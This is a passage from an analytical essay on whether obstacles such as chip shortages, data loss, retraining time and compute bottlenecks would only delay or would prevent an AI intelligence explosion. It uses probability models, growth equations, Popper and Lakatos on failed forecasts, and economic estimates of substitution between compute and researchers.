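| 40 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 80 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

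After eighty years of waiting, both forecasts put the probability that the event will ever happen at 0.44, but their probabilities that it will happen in the next twenty years differ by a factor of three. People can therefore agree on the length of the wait and the chance that it will ever end, yet disagree about how urgent the matter is.

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon applied a similar model to the arrival of AI. They imagined tossing a coin every year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI research began in earnest, without knowing how likely the coin was to come up "AI". If the chance were 10 per cent a year, the chance of 56 years without AI would be only 0.3 per cent. If it were 1 per cent a year, or one in a million, such a wait would be unsurprising. The wait was therefore strong evidence that AI wouldn't arrive within a year, but very weak evidence about whether it would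 take 200 years or two million. They added that the result depends on when one starts counting.

El Louadi counts sixty years without an explosion, but the count should start when an explosion first became possible, and until recently no AI system could do much AI research. The decades after 1965 would have passed without an explosion whether or not there will ever be one, so they are hardly evidence against the claim that one will happen eventually. They do count against Good's prediction, because he expected the necessary machine much sooner. The years since AI began to do useful AI research are better evidence, but there have been only a few.

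A delay with a known cause is also weak evidence that an intelligence explosion will never happen. If the next generation of AI needs chips from a factory that takes four years to build, four years without that generation shouldn't surprise anyone. The wait becomes much stronger evidence against an explosion if the factory opens, the chips arrive and progress still doesn't speed up.

### When something else could end the process

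Even a delay that everyone expected can lower the chance of an intelligence explosion ever happening, if something else might permanently end AI development in the meantime.

Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance of an explosion and a 1 per cent chance of a permanent stop. In the other 89 per cent of cases, the next year begins in the same position. If p is the chance that an explosion ever happens, then p = 0.10 + 0.89p, so p = 0.10/0.11, or 10/11. More generally, if the yearly chances of an explosion and a permanent stop are s and q, the chance that an explosion ever happens is s/(s + q).

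Suppose an obstacle cuts the yearly chance of an explosion to 1 per cent and leaves the yearly chance of a permanent stop unchanged, also at 1 per cent. The probability that an explosion ever happens falls to 0.01/0.02, or one half. The obstacle doesn't make an explosion impossible in any year, but it gives a permanent stop much more time to happen first.

The view that obstacles only delay an explosion is safest when q is zero, because the formula then gives a probability of 1 for any fixed chance of success, however small. If q is even slightly above zero, the length of the delay matters.

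An obstacle that later disappears reduces the chance of an explosion less than one that lasts. Suppose an explosion is impossible for twenty years, after which its yearly chance returns to 10 per cent, while the chance of a permanent stop is 1 per cent a year throughout. AI development then has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving the twenty years, and the overall chance of an explosion is about 74 per cent. Some obstacles might also make a permanent stop less likely. If safety rules made both outcomes ten times less likely each year, the eventual chance of an explosion would still be 10/11, though it would probably take much longer.

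The formula also assumes that the yearly chance of success stays the same. If research keeps getting harder, an explosion may never happen, even if nothing ever stops the search. For example, if the chance of success is 10 per cent in the first year and halves each year after that, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 19 per cent, and almost all of that comes from the first few years.

*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) shows that people who keep searching for an innovation don't always have good prospects of finding it. In the paper's model, a researcher chooses in each period which of several projects to fund, and at most one of them can lead to the innovation. Benkert and Letina prove that if the search is worth starting, it is best to continue until the researcher finds the innovation, although there is some chance that this will never happen. The model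 is about innovation in general, but the same could be true of the search for superintelligence.

### Several obstacles at once

Critics of the hypothesis often list many obstacles, and a long list can make an explosion seem very unlikely. Chalmers says opponents should specify which obstacle they expect to prevent an explosion, while proponents need to argue that there won't be any. That asks too much of proponents who claim only that an explosion will happen eventually, because they can accept that there will be obstacles and argue that people will overcome them. But if there are many obstacles, they have to be right about all of them.

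Suppose people must overcome five obstacles and have an 80 per cent chance of overcoming each. The chance of overcoming all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, but only if the chance for each obstacle is still 80 per cent after people have overcome the ones before it. That may be too low for the later obstacles, because an AI that helped to solve the shortage of chips might also be good at shortening experiments. If the chances were 80 per cent for the first obstacle, 90 per cent for the second and 95 per cent for each of the others, the chance of overcoming all five would be about 62 per cent.

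A single cause could also produce all five obstacles. If investors lost interest in AI, companies might run short of chips, electricity, data centres and researchers at once. If all five obstacles would disappear when investment recovered, and the chance of a recovery was 80 per cent, the chance of overcoming all five would also be 80 per cent.

The calculation is different when only one of several routes has to work. Three independent routes that each have a 40 per cent chance overall give a 78 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If all three succeed or fail together, the chance is still 40 per cent. Real routes are probably somewhere in between. If all three still have a 40 per cent chance overall but depend on better hardware, which has a 70 per cent chance of arriving, and are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent.

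Chalmers discusses a case like this when he considers AI+ systems that don't want to build successors. A proponent might reply that a single system that greatly valued building better ones would be enough. If ten systems decided independently, each with an 80 per cent chance of declining, the chance that all ten declined would be only 11 per cent. Chalmers answers that unless the willing system came first, the others might be able to control it. In that case the decisions would not be independent, and the chance that no system built a successor would be much higher than 11 per cent.

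Independence matters differently when we treat obstacles as evidence. In the first example, a chip shortage multiplied the odds on the eventual claim by about 0.95. Ten independent, equally strong surprises would lower the claim's probability from 0.8 to 0.70, which is no longer trivial. But ten reports of shortages caused by the same investment boom should count as little more than one.

A claim about when an intelligence explosion will happen also depends on whether the delays overlap. Three obstacles that each take ten years to remove will cause a delay of thirty years if people must work on them one after another, but only ten if they can work on all three at once. A forecaster who adds up all the delays may therefore predict a date that is much too late.

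### Forecasts whose dates have passed

Forecasters have been naming dates for more than sixty years. The table lists the predictions that Chalmers cites, along with Good's earlier guess.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Ultraintelligent machine in 1978 | Date passed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Date passed |
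| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Date passed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Still open |

Only Yudkowsky's forecast gives a date for the singularity itself. The others predict when machines that might start one will arrive, so an error in Kurzweil's 2030 date would not weaken the speed claim.

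The pioneers of one AI method after another made optimistic predictions and were then disappointed. Chalmers wrote that many of these predictions "were not obviously unreasonable at the time", so their failure should make people reassess their prior beliefs "in significant ways". He found it less obvious what lesson to draw, and still thought on balance that AI would eventually be possible.

Whether a delay is evidence that AI will never arrive depends partly on how forecasters chose their dates. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that experts and non-experts alike most often predict that AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, and that experts' forecasts look no different from non-experts' or from past forecasts that failed. If people tend to say "about twenty years" whatever the state of the field, another failed forecast is a reason to trust such forecasts less, but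 it is little evidence of whether AI will arrive in fifty years, in two centuries or never.

A failed forecast is more informative if it came from a specific argument. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky based his date on extrapolated hardware trends, and Kurzweil based his on estimates of when people would be able to emulate a brain. If computers become as powerful as a forecaster said was necessary and the predicted AI doesn't appear, hardware can't have been the only thing missing. That also weakens other arguments that treat hardware as enough. Chalmers believed that the biggest bottleneck was software.

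Forecasts of AI can also be too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which centred its forecast of general AI on the 2050s. The blog no longer finds that date plausible, because most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Some forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Three *AI 2027* authors moved their median dates for this later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. These revisions might still be wrong, but people who only wanted to protect a failed forecast would have no reason to bring their dates forward.

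### Whether "only delayed" is an excuse

Some people object that the hypothesis becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters can always say that the explosion is only delayed. This is true of the claim that an explosion will eventually happen, because however many years pass without one, it could still happen later. The philosopher Karl Popper held that claims that say only that something exists can't be falsified, and his example was the claim that some spell summons the devil.

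But evidence can make a claim less likely without contradicting it, as when twenty years without an explosion lowered the probability that one would eventually happen from 0.80 to 0.76. Popper would not have accepted this answer, because he argued that every theory has a probability of zero whatever the evidence, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos explained in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973). Few AI forecasters would go that far. Critics' claim that there will never be an explosion is falsifiable, since a single explosion would refute it, but that doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

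The objection is more serious when a claim that sets a date fails and its supporters revise the claim. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper described several ways to protect any theory from awkward results, such as adding a special assumption, changing a definition or doubting the observations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he let scientists keep a theory and change an auxiliary assumption if they aimed at new predictions that might turn out to be false. He required a new assumption to make the theory easier to test, so that it rules out more than before.

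Popper accepted changes of definition only if people then examined the theory again as if it were new, and he forbade "surreptitious alterations of usage". Someone who predicted a rise within two years and later counts a thirty-year rise as the same explosion would break this rule unless they said they had changed the claim. Popper also gave no weight to the bare promise that somebody would later find a missing derivation. The claim that some unknown method will remove every obstacle to an explosion is a similar promise.

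It can be hard to tell a bad rescue from a good one at the time. Popper's example of a bad one was the physicists FitzGerald and Lorentz's suggestion that moving bodies contract, which explained why an experiment had failed to give the expected result. He originally wrote that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences, but later admitted he was mistaken.

Lakatos thought Popper's standard was too strict, because good scientists often keep a theory that the facts seem to contradict. They protect its central ideas, or "hard core", by adjusting their other assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he called a research programme progressive if each new version predicted surprising facts and some of these predictions came true, and degenerating otherwise. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return,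 and the comet returned as predicted after both men had died. Marxists, however, explained their failed predictions with assumptions that Lakatos said were "all cooked up after the event".

By this standard, the record of the intelligence explosion hypothesis is mixed. Its hard core is Good's idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid rise in intelligence. The predicted dates belong to the surrounding assumptions, and several have proved wrong. But supporters also predicted that AI would speed up AI research, and they did so long before there was any sign of it. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that no inflection point had appeared, but a year later METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic. This is a real success for the hypothesis, though a modest one because a weak feedback loop could also explain the acceleration.

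Lakatos also thought people should be lenient with young research programmes, which may need decades before they make successful predictions. That is reasonable, but on its own it would let supporters of an intelligence explosion postpone its predicted date indefinitely. They can postpone it honestly if their reason for changing the date also gives critics a new way to prove them wrong.

For example, suppose a forecaster predicted an explosion by 2025 and now says that a shortage of chips prevented it. If they say only that it will take a bit longer, nothing that happens in the next few years will be much evidence for or against their view. Suppose instead they say that new factories will end the shortage in 2029, and that the generation time should then halve within two years. They give the halving a 90 per cent chance if their explanation is right and a 20 per cent chance if it is wrong.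 If they start out 50 per cent confident in the explanation and the generation time does halve, their confidence should rise to about 82 per cent. If it doesn't, their confidence should fall to about 11 per cent, and they can't keep blaming the shortage.

Lakatos thought supporters could honestly stay with a research programme that was doing badly, as long as they kept its record public. Yudkowsky did more than Lakatos required. By 2010, as Chalmers notes, he had withdrawn his predicted date and the argument for it, at least eleven years before the prediction could fail.

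## Which obstacles slow the feedback loop and which stop it

In the standard equation researchers use to model recursive self-improvement, one number sets how fast the feedback loop runs, and another, its strength, sets whether the loop speeds up as AI improves. An obstacle can change either number. A forecaster who says a chip shortage will delay an intelligence explosion is assuming that the shortage slows the loop without weakening it.

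### Speed and strength

Let A be some measure of AI capability. The equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

where dA/dt is the rate at which A improves. A larger k makes all improvement faster. (This k is not the feedback strength in the simplified model of Naam's estimate.) The exponent r sets how much better AI helps with further improvement, since doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r.

- If r is 0, better AI makes no difference to the rate, and A grows in a straight line.
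- If r is between 0 and 1, A gains more each year, but its percentage growth keeps falling.
- If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially.
- If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A passes every finite level before a fixed limit date.

The limit date is 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r − 1)), where A₀ is the starting level of A. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the same formula in different notation. If r is 1.2 and A starts at 1, the limit date is 5/k. Halving k moves it to 10/k and doubles the time A takes to reach every level, but the curve has the same shape.

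If r falls from 1.2 to 0.9, the solution becomes A = (1 + 0.1kt)^10, which grows roughly as the tenth power of time. That is fast, but each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, and A no longer becomes infinite at a finite date.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The limit date is useful because it shows that the equation must stop describing reality before then, and A may already be enormous when it does. The table shows how many years four different loops need, if A starts at 1 and k is measured per year.

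| Rise in A | r = 1.2, k = 1 | r = 1.2, k = 0.5 | r = 1, k = 1 | r = 0.9, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Thousandfold | 3.7 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Millionfold | 4.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 29.8 |
| Billionfold | 4.9 | 9.8 | 20.7 | 69.4 |
| Without limit | 5.0 | 10.0 | Never | Never |

Lowering r delays a billionfold rise far more than halving k does, but it delays a hundredfold rise slightly less. If a hundredfold rise is enough for superintelligence, an obstacle that stops the loop from running away could delay it less than one that only slows the loop.

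Some obstacles, such as a chip shortage that ends before AI takes over AI research, change neither number and only make the curve start later.

### Handicaps that stay the same and handicaps that grow

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes one obstacle that lowers k. AI companies now improve their training data partly by paying human experts for demonstrations. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce better data than any that exists, which is harder. It will also invent techniques that no human has written about, whereas today's models learned about existing techniques from millions of articles and programs.

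These problems would slow every step, but the article argues that "the handicap is the same at every stage". Suppose that AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If Forethought is right, a data shortage might stretch the first step to six months and the second to one and a half. Each step would take 50 per cent longer, but the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

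The reasoning is sound if the handicap stays the same. If it grows as AI improves, it also lowers r. Suppose an obstacle slows progress by a further 20 per cent each time A doubles. Then k is proportional to A^−0.32, which has the same effect as lowering r from 1.2 to 0.88. The loop no longer has a limit date, even though no step is much harder than the one before.

To tell whether an obstacle that slows progress today would only delay an explosion, we also need to know how its effect changes as AI improves. Forethought gives a good reason to think that losing human data is a one-time setback. It is less clear that each new technique will be no harder to teach than the last, because later techniques may be more complex.

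### What sets the exponent

Several recent models derive r from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. As Forethought explains, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The other two numbers represent familiar problems in research. λ measures duplicated effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is 0.7, they make progress only about 62 per cent faster, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, percentage growth falls by about 29 per cent each time technology doubles.

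With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 because β is positive. Even exponential growth therefore requires a growing research workforce. Jones suggested that technology had made such growth possible by allowing the population to increase.

AI could strengthen this feedback. If AI does all the research and A measures how efficiently it uses computing power, then the amount of AI labour is L = CA, where C is the computing power available for research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β). The result is the growth equation with

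r = 1 + λ − β and k = δC^λ.

Research can now keep accelerating if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra AI labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2. If ideas get harder to find more quickly and β is 0.8, r falls to 0.9.

A chip shortage reduces C, which appears only in k. With λ at 0.7, halving the computing power lowers k by 38 per cent and moves the limit date from 5/k to about 8.1/k, where k is the original value. In this model, a shortage of any severity only delays that date. That conclusion depends on the assumption that extra AI labour keeps helping when chips are scarce, which may be false.

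*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also ties the threshold to the balance between feedback and increasing difficulty, not to a particular level of intelligence. An AI far more intelligent than people might therefore fail to set off an explosion, while a weaker one might succeed if many easy improvements remained.

Ord points out that this kind of model describes an explosion of AI labour, since A measures efficiency instead of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of feedback. Better capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, while better efficiency gives more output on the tasks it can already do. Efficiency alone won't help much if research is held up by tasks that AI can't do at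 all.

### A fizzle and an explosion

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a simple model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make AI twice as efficient. The same computers can then run two AI researchers, then four, and so on.

In one example of a "fizzle", each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last (two, then six, then 18), and the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In an example of an explosion, each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, so the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and their total time never exceeds eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed only in the explosion.

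Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold rise, would take nearly 19 years in the fizzle and less than eight months in the explosion. A fizzle can also start very fast. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took one month and each later one took 35 per cent longer than the one before, AI software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. That could cause serious problems even though the feedback loop was weakening.

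They also use the letter r, but define it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. The threshold is 1 for both quantities, but other values don't match. In the simplest version of the model, 1.25 software doublings per doubling of research correspond to an exponent of 1.2 in the growth equation. Anyone comparing estimates from different papers has to check which definition of r each paper uses.

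Researchers can estimate this second r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. But past growth in software efficiency may be due in large part to larger training runs, because some new algorithms work well only in larger models. Forethought says that if software would progress half as fast with training compute held fixed, the estimate of r should also be halved, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion driven by software alone. An estimate of 1.5, for example, would become 0.75. The dependence on chips that seemed to cause only a delay in Jones's equation could then prevent a software explosion.

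### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of another, and complements if it can't. Economists often represent the difference with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is computing power, L is research labour, and α is the weight on computing power. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. We set K and L to 1 at their present levels, so Y is also 1, and give the inputs equal weights.

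If ρ is −1, the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L). With computing power fixed, ten times as much research labour multiplies output by about 1.8, a hundred times as much multiplies it by 1.98, and even unlimited labour can only double it. For any negative ρ, the cap is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 16 if ρ is −0.25.

Once output is near the cap, making AI more efficient adds almost nothing to research. The feedback disappears, but ideas still get harder to find, so the exponent falls from 1 + λ − β to about 1 − β, or from 1.2 to 0.5 with the earlier figures. A then grows like the square of time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore treats easy substitution between computing power and labour as a necessary condition for an explosion.

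A hard cap of this kind is a much stronger objection than a shortage of chips, but it lasts only while computing power stays the same, because the cap in the formula rises in proportion to K. If computing power for research doubled every two years, a cap of 2 would become 64 after ten years and about 2,000 after twenty. Progress could resume without an explosion, since its pace would depend on how fast people could add chips while ideas got harder to find.

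A cap on software research might therefore delay an intelligence explosion for decades, until AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. Forethought thinks this feedback would probably be stronger than the software loop. It estimates about a 65 per cent chance that chip technology alone could sustain acceleration, and 80 per cent for chip production alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine feedback between several research sectors with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That condition is important because the bottleneck is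 often a task that stays hard to automate.

### Is the cap really so low?

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries imply caps of about 2 to 100. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gives several reasons to think these figures overstate the problem for AI.

One limitation of these estimates of ρ is that they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would increase AI labour by many orders of magnitude. Under the formula, ten times as much labour raises output to 2.7 times its original level if ρ is −0.25, and to 3.2 times if ρ is 0, which would mean output has no cap. With a million times as much labour, output rises to 14 times its original level if ρ is −0.25 and 1,000 times if ρ is 0. Two values of ρ that look almost the same in the data can therefore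 make the difference between a fizzle and an explosion.

The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers more intelligent or faster at thinking. A better researcher might design an experiment that needs much less computing power, or stop a bad one early. This is a good reason to expect the cap to be higher, but not to expect it to disappear, because even an excellent researcher has to run some experiments.

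Davidson also argues that the relevant input to research is the number of experiments, not computing power itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Better software would then increase both inputs to research, and the feedback could continue without new chips.

A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the scale of the largest models are useful. Davidson answers that companies can run fewer such experiments than they could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This weakens the strictest version of the objection. But total computing power was growing rapidly throughout those years, so the record doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

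Davidson gives more weight to the argument that there are several routes to better AI, some of which, such as improving the software around an existing model, need few large experiments. He expects companies to choose whichever route makes the best use of plentiful AI labour. Yudkowsky had made a similar point by contrasting AI with a nuclear reactor. Uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out, but an intelligent system may look for a way around an obstacle. So ρ may change as research methods change. The cap rules out a software explosion only if AI fails to find a method that needs much less computing power, and a cap estimated from today's methods can't establish that it will fail.

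### The time each generation takes

Improvement is continuous in the growth equation, but developers have to build and train each system before it can help with the next one. This takes time even if researchers and chips are plentiful.

The first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the length of each cycle can matter. As Yudkowsky describes it, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction was this slow because it depended on the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that came late, from the breakdown of fission products. With the same multiplication from prompt neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast, because each generation would have been far shorter.

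Ord's August 2026 paper makes generation time central to the theory of intelligence explosions. Suppose that generation n takes a time Tₙ and adds an amount ΔAₙ to AI capability. He proves that A has a limit date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the improvements add up to infinity.

If generations take half a year, a quarter of a year, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. Capability then passes every finite level within that year, even if each generation adds only one unit. If there is a minimum generation time, only finitely many generations can happen before any given date, so capability cannot pass every finite level by that date, however large the improvements are.

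This requirement doesn't appear in the growth equation because the equation lets improvements compound continuously. With r = 2, for example, it gives hyperbolic growth, in which A becomes infinite at a finite date. If developers instead add A² to A once per generation and the generation time is fixed, growth is still much faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date. Forethought notes that continuous models can also produce this intermediate kind of growth, for example if dA/dt = A log A, but only for a narrow range of equations. When generations take a minimum time, it becomes the normal outcome of strong feedback. Kurzweil, despite his association with the singularity, favoured this kind of growth because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

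Ord's own examples show that the limit date can be a very poor guide to how explosive a process is. In one example, A starts at 1, and generation n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The generation times add up to infinity, so there is no limit date. Yet after four generations, a little over two years in, A has 620 digits.

In the other example, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches its limit date after about a hundred years. After fifty years, A has risen only to about 70, equivalent to average growth of roughly 9 per cent a year.

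Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero, and he is probably right. That would rule out an intelligence explosion as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines it, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, but not a rapid rise to superintelligence.

### Shorter training runs

Eth and Davidson also consider retraining time, but emphasise how much AI could shorten it. Training the most powerful models can take months, which could limit how quickly one generation follows another. But if better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, developers could use part of the gain to train three times as fast and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. Progress can keep accelerating if each run is somewhat shorter than the last. They conclude that retraining would "likely delay an SIE [software intelligence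 explosion] rather than prevent it".

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay from retraining. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to r = 1.2 in the growth equation. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, because developers have to use a doubling of efficiency to halve the training time. This lowers r to about 1.17 and moves the limit date from 5/k to 6/k, a delay of 20 per cent.

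Retraining causes a longer delay if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one version of the article's spreadsheet model, where the first training run lasts 100 days, software goes to infinity in about five months without retraining and 16 months with it. With a 30-day first run, retraining roughly doubles the time. All these estimates assume that developers can keep dividing the work of training among many chips. If they can't, retraining could slow progress much more.

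Both papers can be right about their main claims, because training times can fall a long way and still have a minimum. The effect of that minimum depends on how low it is. Suppose that each generation makes AI 50 per cent better, the first takes 90 days, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. A thousandfold improvement needs 18 generations, or about 765 days. A minimum generation time of one week would make no difference, because the eighteenth generation still takes 15 days. A minimum of 60 days would increase the total to about 1,150 days, a delay of just over a year.

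Training is not the only step that could set a minimum time for each generation. Developers may also have to run long experiments, build factories or check that a new system is safe. Ord notes that some feedback loops take only seconds, such as improving the software around a fixed model, while others take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips. He expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. A loop that takes seconds is therefore little evidence that a whole generation could ever take seconds.

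### Where a rise would level off

Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion could have four phases if generation time has a minimum. At first, people do the research and AI capability grows exponentially at its familiar rate. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling.

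This sequence depends on each generation improving AI by about the same percentage. If the improvements shrank, growth in the third phase might be linear, or the phase might never happen. But the sequence shows that acceleration can end long before improvement does. Someone who saw growth stop accelerating in the third phase might think the explosion had failed while AI was still improving at machine speed.

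*From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects something similar, since natural systems usually slow down long before the date when a hyperbolic curve would become infinite. As with von Foerster's population forecast, how high the curve gets before it slows is what matters. A curve that levels off at twice its starting value hardly explodes, but one that levels off at a million times that value looks hyperbolic for most of the way up.

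Ord lists several ceilings, which differ greatly in how long they would last. Some are nearly fundamental. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. The Sun supplies finite energy, and a civilisation would need a very long time to use many other stars.

Other ceilings are specific to particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip might perform far below the physical limits of computation, and the best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the most intelligent system that could run on the same chip. Training data might lack information about skills that people seldom write down. The first AI to improve itself might also have flaws that stop its improvement early.

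If neural networks hit a ceiling, growth would stop, but it could resume if researchers later found a different approach, in which case the ceiling would only have been a delay. As in Vinge's golden age, though, AI that had stopped improving might not be able to help find that approach.

In their model, Eth and Davidson expect returns to software research to fall to zero at the physical limit of what a fixed amount of hardware can do, so any software explosion has to end. But they see no good reason to think this limit is only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research. They point out that such systems would probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

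### Measuring the loop from inside it

Ord argues that researchers can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion by measuring r over a limited range, unless they make strong assumptions about the form of growth. Whether growth has a limit date depends on the whole future relation between AI capability and its rate of improvement, including at levels that nobody has reached.

Suppose r is usually 1.2 but drops to 0.9 while A rises from 10 to 100, without any sudden jump in the rate of improvement. Researchers studying AI in that range would correctly find that each doubling took longer than the last, and might conclude that the loop had fizzled. If r then returned to 1.2, the limit date would only move from 5/k to about 7.5/k. If r stayed at 0.9, there would be no limit date. Measurements from within the range would look the same in both cases.

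It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that faster-than-exponential growth must have a limit date. If AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, growth would be faster than exponential but would have no limit date.

Measurement is hardest near the threshold, where small differences matter most. As A increases tenfold, percentage growth rises by about 12 per cent if r is 1.05 and falls by about 11 per cent if r is 0.95. Noisy benchmarks, new chips and changes in spending could easily hide a difference of that size. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the basic equation can't show how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth, or how much a delay before companies use new systems would matter.

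Ord still treats an r above 1 as evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as evidence against one. He recommends also tracking how r changes and how far generation times can fall, and suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. These reports would be valuable because a minimum generation time limits the speed of any explosion, whatever the exponent is.

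### Sorting the obstacles

An obstacle can change when AI capability starts to rise, how fast it rises, the level at which it stops, or whether progress speeds up as AI improves. The same obstacle can have a different effect if it lasts longer or grows as AI becomes more capable.

| Obstacle | What it changes | When the effect would be different |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage that ends before AI takes over research | Date | If every generation needs a new factory, it also slows the pace |
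| Less computing power for research | Pace | If extra AI labour can't make up for it, the kind of growth changes |
| Loss of training data from human experts | Pace | If the handicap grows as AI improves, the kind of growth may change |
| Minimum time for training or experiments | Pace, and no limit date | If the minimum is years long, the rise may be too slow to be an explosion |
| Hard cap on research with fixed computing power | Kind of growth | If AI can speed up chip production or needs fewer chips for experiments, it may be only a delay |
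| Duplicated effort and harder ideas | Kind of growth, if they outweigh the extra AI labour | If they don't outweigh it, acceleration is slower but continues |
| Limits of silicon chips or neural networks | Ceiling | If researchers find a better technology, the rise can resume |
| Physical limits on energy and computation | Ceiling | If they are far above human level, they come too late to prevent an explosion |

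## What the evidence from AI research shows about the obstacles

A chip shortage merely delays a software explosion if AI researchers can get more out of the chips they have, and prevents one if they can't. Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to find out which is true by looking at how AI companies spend their money.

### Chips and researchers at four companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing power can easily replace researchers, companies should buy much more of it per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, a change in price should hardly affect how much computing power companies buy per employee.

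The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. It is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. (In the constant-elasticity formula, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).)

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ with two models. In the first, the inputs to research are staff and computing power, and σ is 2.58. At that value, companies use six times as much computing power per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing power. In the second, the inputs are staff and experiments near the scale of the company's largest models. The number of such experiments depends on the computing power for research divided by the computing power for training. This model gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate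 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

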